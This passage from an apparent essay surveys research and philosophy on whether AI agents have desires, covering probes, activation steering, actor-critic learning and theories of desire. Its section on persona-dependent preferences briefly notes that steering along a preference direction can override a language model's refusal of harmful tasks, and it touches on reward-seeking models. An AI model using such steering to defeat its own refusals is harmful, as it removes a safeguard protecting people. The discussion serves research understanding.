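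Large activations are a concern here as well, because zeroing them can harm a model whatever they encode. In layer 2, the researchers compared the value neurons with several other kinds of neuron known to be unusually large or influential. Zeroing the most damaging of these other kinds lowered accuracy on the harder maths problems by 9.4 points, while zeroing the value neurons lowered it by 38.2. Size alone is therefore unlikely to explain the value neurons' effect in this layer.

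Information about value may also remain after the neurons are zeroed. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows that removing a single probe direction does not remove the information the probe detected, and recommends training a new probe on the altered activations before drawing conclusions. Zeroing a group of neurons is a different operation, but the same check would help. If a new probe could still predict success from the other 99 per cent of neurons, the fall in accuracy would not show that the model needs an estimate of value.

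A fall in accuracy when the value neurons are zeroed also doesn't show how the model uses an estimate of its success. It might check its work more often when the estimate is low. Suppose a model rechecks its reasoning 10 per cent of the time when the estimate is 0.8 and 50 per cent when it is 0.2. Copying in the neurons' activations from a failing attempt should then make it check more often, even when the current attempt is going well. Zeroing the neurons can't test this, because it may damage the reasoning as well as the estimate. Xu and colleagues leave steering experiments to future work, so for now there is better evidence that the value neurons predict success than that they act as motives.

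### A goal on a text map

Unlike a value signal, which might be useful for many tasks, a goal signal has to pick out a particular outcome. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a goal signal in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI reasoning model, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model received a whole maze as text, with the goal square marked, and chose one move at a time.

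The model usually moved sensibly, but objects with no use in the task could divert it. When the maze contained a key and no door, the model still collected the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The model seems to be drawn to the key because of its earlier training, as the mouse was to the corner.

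The researchers trained probes on activations at the last few tokens of the prompt, after the model had read the maze but before it began to reason. Given a square's coordinates, each probe classified the square as the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. A small neural network was correct about 70 per cent of the time, rising to 75.7 per cent on 11 × 11 grids, where a linear probe reached only 39.1 per cent. The probe labelled several squares around the goal as the goal, but its top prediction for the goal's position was still less than two steps off on average, even on 15 × 15 grids.

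Arghal and colleagues then compared each move with the best moves on the decoded map and found that an average of 82.5 per cent matched. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 per cent would have been correct on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many errors came from a poor internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

Their other figures weaken that conclusion. They also report how often moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid, which is enough to work out roughly how 100 moves divide up:

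| Move is among the best on | 7 × 7 grids | 15 × 15 grids |
|---|---|---|
| Both maps | 89 | 66 |
| Real grid only | 9 | 13 |
| Decoded map only | 1 | 13 |
| Neither | 1 | 8 |

If the decoded map guided the model, it should predict the model's moves better than the real grid does when the two disagree. It does much worse on small grids and equally well on the largest ones, so many of the map's errors may come from the probe rather than the model. Arghal and colleagues got a better fit by allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but allowing more positions also makes more moves count as correct.

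After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75 to 60 per cent, and the probe found the goal less often. But a probe for the next move improved from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent. The distance to the goal, which determines the value of a state in these mazes, could still be read with an average error of about three steps.

So the model still had some information about the goal. By this stage it has usually selected a move, and the activations just before its answer may need to carry little else. The model can also still use the maze in its prompt. Similarly, the actor in the assembly-line inspector needed only "accept" or "reject", not the reasons for either.

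In preliminary patching experiments, the researchers made pairs of mazes in which moving the agent or the goal changed the correct move, then copied activations from one run to the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's choice in 456 attempts, but copying every layer at once did. According to the main text, this worked only for the maze tokens and the token just before the action, but according to an appendix, patching all layers always worked.

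Copying every layer's activations at the maze tokens is nearly the same as showing the model the other maze, and copying them just before the action is nearly the same as copying the answer, so neither isolates a goal signal. By contrast, editing the mouse's cheese channels in just one layer affected its route. The grid-world probes found information about the goal, but the evidence that this information guides the model's moves is much weaker.

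### A preference signal that changes choices

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that an internal evaluation affects what a language model does. The researchers looked for a representation of how favourable something is to the model in its current context. Such a representation is evaluative, like representing an ice cream as good, rather than descriptive, like representing it as cold.

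Researchers gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B thousands of pairs of tasks and asked them to choose one from each pair to complete. From these choices they calculated a score for every task, then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the models' activations. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

A probe could predict a model's choices just by recognising the kinds of task the model tends to pick. To rule that out, Gilg and colleagues kept the tasks the same and told Gemma to play an evil character. The probe normally scored harmless tasks 4.52 points above harmful ones, but under the evil prompt it scored the harmful ones 1.15 points higher. A similar probe on a separate network that only encodes text scored the harmless tasks higher in both conditions. The signal in Gemma therefore seems to follow the preferences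 of whichever character the model is playing.

Steering with the probe's direction also changes the model's choices, at least in Gemma. The researchers added the direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Depending on the sign, the model chose a given task about 1 per cent or 99 per cent of the time. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The project's earlier write-up, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, had reported a much weaker effect.

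When Gilg and colleagues steered only one of two harmless tasks, lowering its score controlled the model's choice, but raising it made the model only slightly more likely to choose that task. They suggest that the model already rates most ordinary tasks near the top. Similarly, subtracting the cheese vector changed the mouse's behavior, but adding it had no effect.

The same methods produced no comparable steering effect in Qwen. It also isn't clear that the direction represents liking in particular, because it separates true statements from false ones, and steering along it can override a model's refusal to do something harmful. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) found that several kinds of evaluative judgement in language models lie mostly along one dimension. The direction may represent something as broad as approval, which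 a model could use both to choose a task and to accept a claim.

In the talk slides *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin distinguishes two things a state might have to do to count as evaluating something: track how good or bad the thing is, and motivate a suitable action, such as approaching or avoiding it. There is evidence that Gemma's preference direction does both. Butlin, who supervised the Gemma project, thinks the signal comes more from the model's ability to play characters than from reinforcement learning.

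### Preferred outcomes and effort

Choosing between two tasks is a simple action, but desires also lead people to work for what they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do the same.

Seven models chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people from a particular country. Their choices formed consistent rankings, which predicted new choices 94.4 per cent of the time on average. Each model then wrote competition entries, which were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each model was told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. That outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of its ranking. Three other language models judged the entries without seeing the outcomes.

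| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the changed version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Added plea for the model's best work | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

Preferred outcomes made no clear difference, either overall or in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The uncertainty range for the overall figure is 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, which is consistent with at most a small average effect. The plea for better work succeeded in 25 of the 28.

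Zhou and Ackerman addressed several obvious objections. A direct plea improved the models' work, so they were not already doing their best. Larger differences in preference did not produce larger differences in quality. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help either.

One reader of the study's informal summary, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes appeared in the same prompts and did lower the quality of the work, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. That is a fair answer, though a model might be trained to react to any mention of a bioweapon whether or not it believes the story. The prompts also told the models to focus only on the essay topic, which may have encouraged them to ignore the prize.

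One result hints that disliked outcomes have some effect on the quality of the models' work. The largest differences in preference went with a difference in quality, but only for political policies. The summary attributes this to worse work for policies the models ranked low, since work for favoured policies was no better than work with no outcome attached.

Another reader pointed to research in which models' reports of how much they liked a task matched their choices. The author replied that liking a task may be a prediction of doing it well. If so, the preference signal in Gemma might just be an estimate of success. Based on the cheese prompts, though, the signal seems to be more than that. Telling a model that it hates cheese shouldn't make it worse at tasks about cheese, yet the probe's scores fell along with the model's choices.

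The results on choice and on effort are compatible. Gilg and colleagues offered models the preferred option directly, whereas in the competition a model had to write a better essay to get the outcome it preferred. Leela's knight sacrifice is a means to an end in this way, but the essays show no sign of the same structure. The two studies also used different models, and one measured preferences over tasks while the other measured preferences over events in the world. A direct test would enter Gemma in the essay competition and steer its preference direction on the words that describe the prize. If judges then preferred the essays, and steering the same direction on an irrelevant phrase made no difference, the signal would affect more than choices between options already on offer.

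## Whether the critic is only a training aid

For many agents, the critic is a training aid and not part of the agent itself. Developers can train a capable policy without one. GRPO uses the average score of a group of answers instead, and the robot policy π0.5 learned by imitating demonstrations. When training does involve a critic, engineers can often delete it afterwards without changing the agent's behavior. But some programs look up value estimates every time they choose a move, and others keep learning after release, so whether the policy-only claim holds depends on the design.

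### The case for leaving the critic out

Turner argues that reward is not the agent's target. The argument concerns methods such as PPO, in which reward changes the policy's weights after the policy has acted. Turner suggests that if you enjoy a pizza with friends, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led you there, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby. You become more likely to go for pizza again, even if you never thought about reward.

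Turner argues that training can select policies for earning a lot of reward without producing policies that aim at reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that aim at it. Training also selects for whatever goes along with reward. If the goal is the only red object in a game, a policy that seeks red objects earns as much as one that seeks reward.

Ringer's *Models Don't Get Reward* describes training from the network's side. If the network were conscious, it would repeatedly wake up in some environment with no memories, act for a while and black out, with slightly different inclinations each time. It would never receive a reward. Ringer compares training to breeding from the dogs that sit on command, rather than giving a dog biscuits for sitting. A reader pointed out that actor-critic agents include a value function that learns directly from rewards.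 Ringer replied that this makes no difference to what the policy receives, because the critic only affects how the training program scores actions the policy has already taken.

Butlin similarly points out that a reward that follows a decision can't affect how the network processed the input behind that decision. There are exceptions, such as algorithm distillation, in which a transformer receives its earlier rewards in its input and can take them into account when it acts. Even then, it is the policy that uses the rewards.

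Another of Ringer's readers objected that when the policy and critic share weights, training the critic passes information about reward to the policy. That is true, but the policy keeps those weights after the critic is removed.

Turner has since given up one supporting argument. He had thought that policies would rarely think about reward early in training, so there would be no such thoughts to reinforce. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and Turner now considers reward-seeking models more likely than he did in 2022. This doesn't undermine the policy-only claim, because a model that wanted reward would have that desire in its policy.

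The case for leaving out the critic is strong for frozen policies trained by these methods, but it doesn't show that the policies have desires, and it may not extend to other algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target* mentions that the writer gwern disagrees with Turner and argues that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of algorithms.

### Agents that consult values when they choose

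Suppose a robot comes to a fork. Turning left earns 1 point and ends the episode. Turning right earns nothing yet but leads to a room with a value of 4, which is worth 3.6 at the fork if γ is 0.9. The table shows which way four kinds of agent usually turn after learning this, and what happens if an engineer sets all their value estimates to 0 or reverses their signs.

| Agent | Values intact | Values set to 0 | Values reversed |
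|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | Right | Right | Right |
| Planner that also predicts rewards | Right | Left | Left |
| Agent with action values only | Right | No preference | Left |
| Policy that is still learning | Right | Right at first, then more and more often left | Right at first, then more and more often left |

The planner scores each path by adding the rewards it predicts along the way to the discounted value of the state where the path ends. Left scores 1 and right scores 3.6. With the values set to 0, left still scores 1 but right scores 0. The robot then goes left for the immediate point, because the planner no longer counts rewards that come after the path ends.

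MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, is a planner of roughly this kind, although it also has a policy that suggests which actions to examine. It learns a model of the game and predicts both rewards and values. Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* explains why it helps to have both. If the value drops sharply along an imagined path, an agent that predicts only values can't tell whether its estimates are inconsistent or it has just collected a reward.

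Ringer is willing to say that MuZero's search "wants" plans that score highly on its value function. A reader thought that if predicted rewards also count towards the score, it would be fair to say that the whole system wants reward. They do count in games that give rewards along the way, but they are learned estimates too and can be wrong. *The Tail and the Judge* (2026), a thesis on reinforcement learning, describes how planning agents fail as a result. The agent carries out whichever action sequence its world model scores highest, so a scoring error can lead directly to a bad action.

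AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, also uses value estimates during play. Butlin points out that its value network evaluates possible future positions and so changes the probability of the moves that lead to them, without any reward or learning. Removing the value estimates can change which move Leela's search formula selects. In the earlier example, a quiet move scored 0.1 for its average value and 0.11 for the bonus based on the policy's probability, while a sacrifice scored 0.9 and 0.04. If every value were 0, only the bonuses would remain, and the search would visit the quiet move next instead of the sacrifice.

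The bonus for a move shrinks as the search visits that move more often. If all the values are equal, the visits end up roughly in proportion to the policy's probabilities, with 60 to the quiet move for every 5 to the sacrifice. The search then adds nothing to the policy except where it reaches the end of a game and can use the real result. Reversing the values would be worse than deleting them, because the search would choose moves as if both players were trying to lose, and with enough visits it would override the policy's sensible suggestions.

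Leela's network alone fails Sandmann and colleagues' "forgotten" puzzles, but Leela solves most of them with search, which gives a rough idea of how much search matters. But removing search removes both the exploration of future positions and the use of value estimates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the values.

A deep Q-network, or DQN, has no separate policy at all. It outputs an action value for each action, which estimates the future reward from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, gives the basic learning rule:

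Q_new(s, a) = Q_old(s, a) + α × [ reward + γ × max Q_old(next state, b) − Q_old(s, a) ]

Here α sets the size of the step, and the maximum is over the actions b available in the next state. A common rule is to take the highest-valued action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. At the fork, the action values are 3.6 for right and 1 for left, so with ε at 0.1 the robot turns right with probability 0.95. Adding 10 to both values doesn't change that probability. Reversing their signs makes the robot turn left with probability 0.95, and setting both to 0 leaves no difference in value to favor either turn.

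Butlin thinks a DQN's outputs are more like feelings of motivation than like pleasant or unpleasant experiences, because they come at the end of the evaluation and don't feed into further thinking. That may count against their being experiences, but hardly against calling them desire-like.

We could defend the policy-only claim by defining the policy as whatever turns observations into actions, but the claim would then no longer imply that value estimates only help with training. Under that definition, a DQN's network and choice rule would be its policy, and AlphaGo's value network would be part of AlphaGo's policy.

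### Agents that keep learning

*Two notions of a goal* observes that learning and acting can be separated in an agent whose training ends, but happen at the same time in continual learners such as humans. A robot that keeps learning at the fork still chooses with its policy, so changing the critic doesn't affect its next turn, but does affect what it learns from that turn.

Suppose the robot turns right 95 per cent of the time, which makes the value of the fork 0.95 × 3.6 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.47. If the advantage is the one-step difference, turning right has an advantage of 3.6 − 3.47 = 0.13 and turning left one of 1 − 3.47 = −2.47. Now hold all the critic's estimates at 0. Turning right has an advantage of 0, so it teaches the robot nothing, but each left turn has an advantage of 1 and makes the next one more likely. With the signs reversed, the advantages are −0.13 for right and 4.47 for left,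 and the drift is faster. (If the critic were free to learn, it would gradually correct its estimates.)

This happens because the critic's estimate for the room stands in for the points the robot would collect there. If the training program instead waits for the episode to end and uses the critic only as a baseline, the result is different. Write p for the probability of turning right, G for the return after each turn and V for the critic's estimate at the fork. The average change in the score for "right" is proportional to

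p × (1 − p) × (G_right − V) − (1 − p) × p × (G_left − V) = p × (1 − p) × (G_right − G_left)

V cancels out, so a wrong baseline can make individual updates much noisier, but on average the policy still moves towards the better turn. A critic used this way is much closer to a mere training aid. PPO usually mixes the two uses.

The policy-only claim can therefore apply to an agent if the program chooses actions from the policy's output alone and no critic is still changing the policy. Frozen PPO agents qualify, as does the Sokoban network at test time. A released language model also qualifies if it isn't learning and no learned scorer is used to choose among its answers. AlphaGo, AlphaZero, MuZero and DQN agents don't qualify. Leela qualifies only when its network plays without the search program, although the weights are the same either way.

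An agent that keeps learning is harder to classify. Its policy contains whatever guides its present actions, but its critic helps determine what it will pursue later. The first premise of the policy-only argument excludes what happened during learning, but this agent has no finished learning period to exclude.

### Causing a desire and being part of it

The critic affected what the policy learned even in agents that the claim covers. When Garcin and colleagues gave a separate critic an extra training objective, the actor's features often changed in the same direction as the critic's, but by less. The two networks shared no weights, and in PPO the only link between them was the critic's contribution to the advantages.

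They considered two explanations. The critic might influence which situations the actor visits, so that the actor sees more of the information the critic is learning to use. Or the advantages might train the actor to extract that information better from whatever it sees.

The results favoured the first explanation. In most cases, applying MICo to the critic made the agent's observations more informative about value and about which states follow one another. Training the critic to predict the effects of actions made the observations more informative about which action the agent had taken. Information about which level the agent was playing hardly changed, as expected, because the policy doesn't choose its level. Training the critic with MICo did not significantly change the share of the available value information that the actor kept.

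This influence usually lowered performance, but not always. Garcin and colleagues found that training the actor to predict advantages had little effect by itself and that applying MICo to the critic hurt performance, but that doing both sharply improved PPO agents. They suggest that the actor's extra objective can cancel the bias the critic introduces.

The study didn't measure goals, but a critic could affect them. The mouse's attraction to the corner depended on where the cheese had been during training. A critic that changes which parts of a game an agent experiences could similarly change which features the policy comes to favour.

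If the critic is only a training aid, it would be a cause of the policy's desires but not part of them. A copy of the trained policy gives every action the same probability as the original does, even on a machine that has never run a critic. If the original had a state that guided it towards cheese, so does the copy. One could object that a state's history helps determine what it represents, just as a perfect forgery of a banknote differs from a real one only in where it came from. But even then the critic would not be part of the policy's desires, just as the mint is not part of the banknote.

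The distinction is harder to maintain for an agent that keeps learning, because the critic is still shaping its inclinations. Removing the critic would leave the agent's present inclinations unchanged, but experience would no longer revise them in the same way.

### One agent or two

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as something that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. An existing thermostat isn't an agent by this definition, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. By the same reasoning, the paper counts the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy.

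They also analyse an actor and critic that face a single decision. The actor chooses an action, which leads to a state and then a reward R. The critic predicts a reward for every action, and Y is its prediction for the one the actor chose. The actor's objective is to maximise Y, and the critic's is to maximise −(R − Y)², which is highest when Y equals R.

The actor responds to changes in the world only through the critic. Suppose there are two buttons, and only the right one gives a reward. The critic predicts 0 for left and 1 for right, so the actor presses right. If the reward moves to the left button but the critic's predictions stay fixed, the actor keeps pressing right and gets nothing. Once the critic learns about the change, the actor switches to left.

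Kenton and colleagues' method therefore identifies two agents, neither of which has the reward as its objective. They warn against a simpler model that treats only the critic as an agent, because it would imply that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. They also say that a coarser description, with one agent pursuing reward, is accurate. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, prove this for the one-step case. Their single-agent model leaves out the critic and has the agent choose the action that maximises reward. It makes the same predictions as the detailed model about the variables they share, including when someone intervenes on the system.

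One of Ringer's readers informally asked much the same question, whether we could say that the model and the selection process together want the reward. In the one-step case, at least, we can describe them that way without getting any predictions wrong. But the proof is about how a whole training system responds to changes. It doesn't show that the system contains a desire in the sense that matters here, an internal state that guides action.

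The verdict also depends on how researchers set up the model. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the same causal model can be written with or without separate variables for the rules that govern its parts, and Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent in only one version. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables the model includes.

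The answer for a frozen policy also seems to depend on whether it can observe the change. The mouse can adapt when the cheese moves, but not when the cheese's worth changes.

### Desires in a learned value function

Byrnes agrees with Turner that a trained agent generally isn't trying to maximise its reward signal. But he is considering agents that plan with a learned model of the world, and he thinks their desires are in their value estimates. He uses "desires" to mean whatever in an agent's thinking leads it to choose one option over another when it is considering both.

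He pictures such an agent as two characters. One plans according to her desires. The other is a simple-minded demon who can see the reward signal and edits those desires to match it. If she rates an outcome at 10 and it brings a reward of −5, the demon lowers the rating of whatever she was thinking about at the time. Her desires correspond to the learned value function and reward predictions, and the demon corresponds to the procedure that updates them.

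The policy-only claim treats the critic as one thing, but Byrnes separates the critic's value estimates from the procedure that trains them. Engineers can switch off the training procedure and keep using the estimates, as in AlphaGo, in which case the procedure is only a training aid but the estimates are still part of the running system.

Byrnes thinks human brains work somewhat like this, with an extra step. Parts of the brain predict the consequences of a plan, such as eating a lot of food, and the hypothalamus and brainstem assign a value to those consequences. The same plan gets a higher value when you are hungry than when you are full, without any new learning. The mouse in the maze has nothing comparable, since its weights fix how it responds to cheese.

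None of this contradicts the policy-only claim for frozen PPO agents. Byrnes says that an agent trained without a built-in model may or may not plan, depending on the details of its network. But his view limits which agents the claim covers, and that limit could matter more in future. A discussion of his later post, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, quotes David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers. They write that training language models on human feedback "side-stepped the need for value functions", and suggest that the field lost something valuable. If designers bring value functions back into the choice of actions, the claim will cover fewer agents.

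Seth Herd, who has worked on computational models of the brain's reward system, suggests that human values may largely be a critic's estimates. On this view, when people imagine an outcome before acting, a system involving dopamine and the amygdala estimates how good it would be. Most of the detailed evidence comes from animals that learn to expect food or water a few seconds ahead. Herd acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of how the system handles something as abstract as freedom.

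A reader objected that heroin would excite their reward system, yet they don't want any. They argued that their life so far has stored this aversion in the actor, so anyone who examined only their reward circuitry would get their values wrong. Herd answered that the critic also rates the consequences people foresee, such as withdrawal and a life of petty theft. He agreed that people sometimes act out of habit, with the critic involved only afterwards.

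The objection works against identifying values with whatever would trigger reward, but it is weaker against identifying them with learned estimates, because someone who has never taken heroin can't have learned a high estimate from taking it. Still, if Herd is right about habits, human motivation is divided between the actor and the critic.

### Values in the options an agent considers

Aronowitz argues that looking for states that rate options isn't enough, because values can also lie in how an agent divides up the options. Her example is Masha, who grew up following Jewish religious law and is now an atheist. Masha no longer thinks keeping meat and dairy apart matters, but when she plans lunch she still asks whether to have meat or dairy. Someone who asked "spicy or not?" might end up with a different lunch. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still values something about her former life, even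 though her explicit preferences don't show it.

One could reply that such divisions merely reflect values stored elsewhere. Aronowitz accepts this for some artificial agents. Suppose designers want a robot to escape from hedge mazes quickly. They fix the reward first, then choose the map that gives the best plans for the least computation. Once we know the reward, the mazes and the robot's limits, we learn nothing more about the robot's values from the map.

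Masha's way of dividing up lunch can't be worked out from her current values in this way. It has its own history, and rebuilding it whenever her values changed would take a lot of effort. Aronowitz therefore thinks that in humans such divisions partly make up what a person values.

Aronowitz's evidence for the psychological part of the argument is indirect. Studies show that how people divide events depends on their background. For instance, French speakers watching a video were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when someone changed direction. But she knows of no study that tests whether people's former values still affect how they divide up their options.

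Designers usually fix the list of actions for an artificial agent, as they did for the mouse's five. In AlphaZero's search, however, the policy strongly influences which moves are examined. Suppose it gives a sacrifice a probability of 0.001 and a safe move 0.9, and the safe move has an average value of 0.3. If unvisited moves start with a value of 0 and c stays at 1.5, the search will make more than 40,000 visits before it tries the sacrifice, no matter how high a value the value network would assign to the resulting position.

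The low probability probably reflects what earlier searches found, so at first it may only record old value estimates. But if an engineer then altered the value network to favour sacrifices, the search would still skip many of them, much as Masha still asks about meat and dairy, until further training changed the policy.

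## What theories of desire make of the evidence

Checking the code can show whether an agent needs its critic when it acts, but it can't settle whether the policy has desires, because philosophers disagree about what a desire is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) starts with someone who wants tea. She tends to make some, the thought of it pleases her, her mind keeps returning to it, and it seems to her a good idea. On most theories, her state is a desire because of one of these effects or because of their common cause.

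The mouse from the maze experiments is a good test case. Its weights no longer change, and we can suppose an engineer has deleted its value head. Both the cheese and the top-right corner still attract it.

### Desire as a disposition to act

The most widely held theories tie desire to action. In the simplest version, an agent desires something if it is disposed to act in ways that bring it about. The mouse easily meets this condition, since it often finds its way to cheese in mazes it has never seen. But a woman who stutters is also disposed to stutter, and she has no desire to. Similarly, the mouse settles in a dead end near the corner in some mazes, and the simple theory would count that as a desire to be in a dead end.

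On a stricter version, an agent desires something if it is disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to bring that thing about. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes a similar definition from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, on which wanting cheese means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to get cheese if one's beliefs were true.

In steering experiments, Mini and colleagues could often send the mouse to an empty square by activating channel 55, which tracks the cheese. A false belief about the cheese's location would have the same effect. If the channel carries such a belief, the mouse went where the cheese would have been had the belief been true, as an agent that wants cheese should. The result therefore counts in favour of the mouse having a desire for cheese, even though it counts against that desire being in the channel. The desire would be a disposition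 of the whole policy, which no activation has to represent.

Beliefs and desires should also be able to vary separately, or talking about them adds little to a description of the mouse's habits. Editing the cheese channels seems to change the mouse's belief without changing its attraction to the cheese. Nobody has clearly changed the attraction without changing the belief, because subtracting the cheese vector probably hides the cheese, and the top-right vector may only signal an open path. Behaviour alone can't show whether an edit changed a belief or a desire, since Stalnaker defines the two in terms of each other, and reversing the toy mouse's beliefs had the same effect on its moves as reversing its appetite.

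The condition "whatever it believes" is harder for language models to meet. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* found that its models were disposed to pick a preferred outcome from a pair but apparently not to work for it. The mouse can only move or stay put, so it has little opportunity to fail this test.

Action-based theories usually measure a desire's strength by whether the agent would act on it over a rival desire when it can't satisfy both. The mouse usually chooses the cheese over the corner, but less often when the cheese is further away, so by this measure its desire for the cheese weakens with distance. But a parent may do less for a child when sleepy, or when the benefit is a month off, without caring any less about the child. A theory that equates strength with the disposition to act has difficulty allowing for this. Theories that separate a desire from its effects can say that the mouse's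 desire stays constant and distance interferes with its effect on behavior. The maze data fit either explanation.

Another problem is that beliefs can produce dispositions too. A nervous tennis player who believes that a certain serve will cause a double fault may become more likely to serve that way without wanting to. Some philosophers therefore define desires as states whose function is to produce action, and many of them think a state gets its function from its history.

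In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) uses this idea to explain why reinforcement learning produces agents with goals and training an image classifier doesn't. A classifier learns the right label for each picture separately, and its answers don't affect which picture comes next. A reinforcement learner's actions do affect what it observes next, and training can strengthen an action because of rewards that arrive much later.

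This account makes it harder to say whether the mouse wants to reach the corner. Training strengthened moves towards the corner because the cheese was always near it. If that history fixes the function of those moves, their function may be to get cheese, in which case a mouse that walks past the cheese to the corner is malfunctioning. On a purely dispositional theory, the same mouse is getting something it wants. Editing the activations can't show which description is right, because both imply the same result for every edit.

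Interpretationists pay even less attention to the inside of the network. For Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well. Many interpretationists add that treating it this way must explain the behaviour better than treating it as an artefact. Langosco and colleagues' comparison of agent and device explanations is close to a numerical version of this test. An interpretationist can treat the steering results as further behaviour to explain, but won't expect to find the desire in any one channel.

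### Desire as a source of learning

Timothy Schroeder, later with Nomy Arpaly, defends a reward theory of desire, on which wanting something intrinsically is treating it as a reward, meaning that it triggers a certain kind of learning. On this view, desire commonly causes action, but action is not part of what desire is. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, retells their example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer who steps back as his partner approaches. His partner smiles. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, the theory implies that he wanted the smile, or the approval behind it.

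People keep many desires while asleep, so the theory identifies a desire with a lasting arrangement of the brain's reward system, not with the learning signal. Pober compares this arrangement to a light bulb. The bulb is there even when it is off, and a representation of the thing desired can switch it on.

The mouse's goal signal fails to qualify, as we can see by following the cheese through training and deployment:

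1. During training, the mouse reaches the cheese when the critic's estimate is 6. The reward is 10 and the episode ends, so the one-step difference is 10 − 6 = 4. The training program makes the last move more likely.
2. Engineers freeze the weights and delete the value head. The mouse reaches some more cheese. The game may still award 10 points, but no program compares them with an expectation, and no weight changes.
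3. Researchers activate channel 55 at an empty square and the mouse goes there. Again, no weight changes.
4. The reward theory requires a representation of cheese to be able to drive learning. In the frozen policy it drives only movement.

Even if the edit worked in every maze, it would show only that channel 55 controls where the mouse goes, which isn't enough for desire on this theory.

Even during training, it is unclear whether the network treats cheese as a reward. The 10 points come from the game's code, which doesn't depend on the network's representation of the cheese, but that representation can affect the critic's estimate of future reward. Suppose the estimate normally rises from 7 to 9 when the mouse steps towards the cheese, a difference of +2 if we ignore discounting. If researchers overwrote the cheese channels so that the later estimate was 3, the difference would be −4, and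 training would make the step less likely. This experiment could show that representing cheese helps to drive learning, but researchers would have to do it while the weights were still changing.

Tan argues that, on the reward theory, an actor-critic system could have desires if it can represent things as rewards, even if it has no feelings and no disposition to move a body. The critic would then correspond more closely to the desire than the policy would.

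Someone who thinks the frozen mouse wants cheese could compare it to a sleeping person, whose reward system is intact but temporarily inactive. This seems fair if the training program is only paused, but not if the policy is running by itself on another machine. An engineer could attach that policy to a program that rewards cheese or to one that rewards the corner, and the same weights would then learn from different events. The reward system is therefore part of the training program, not the policy. A policy running by itself is more like a person who has lost their reward system and, according to the reward theory, no longer wants coffee but still makes it every morning.

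Many people will find this hard to believe. The theory already has a similar problem with creatures that learn but don't act, since it allows a creature to desire sunny days without enjoying them or being inclined to do anything about the weather. Schroeder replies that desire is a natural kind, so science has to discover what it is. He thinks we should look for whatever causes the actions, feelings and thoughts we associate with wanting, and that in humans this is the reward system.

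Someone who thinks the mouse has desires could use the same method and point out that something else causes a frozen policy's actions. Schroeder could answer that a state with a different cause is a different kind of state, however similar the behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention a standard complaint that it is chauvinistic to take a theory's definitions from human psychology in this way.

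The most promising reply is that some networks can learn without changing their weights. A transformer trained by algorithm distillation can do this, and Demircan and colleagues found signs of such learning in a language model, though the mouse can't do it because it has no memory. If a network that learns this way represented an outcome as a reward and learned from it while running, its frozen policy could have a desire even on the reward theory.

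### Reward received and reward expected

Pober agrees that desires are states of the reward system but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong ones. They identify desires with how the system responds to reward received. Pober objects that a desire should help cause the action that gets the desired thing, but this response comes only after the action.

He illustrates the timing with an experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues. Monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the left-hand lever when a light blinked. At first, their dopamine systems responded when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned the task, the systems responded to the light instead. If the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting, the learning signals are as follows.

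| | When the light blinks | When the juice arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Early trials | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| Later trials | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |

Each sum is the reward plus the new expectation, minus the old one. The monkey presses the lever after the light, when its expectation has risen but it has not yet received the juice.

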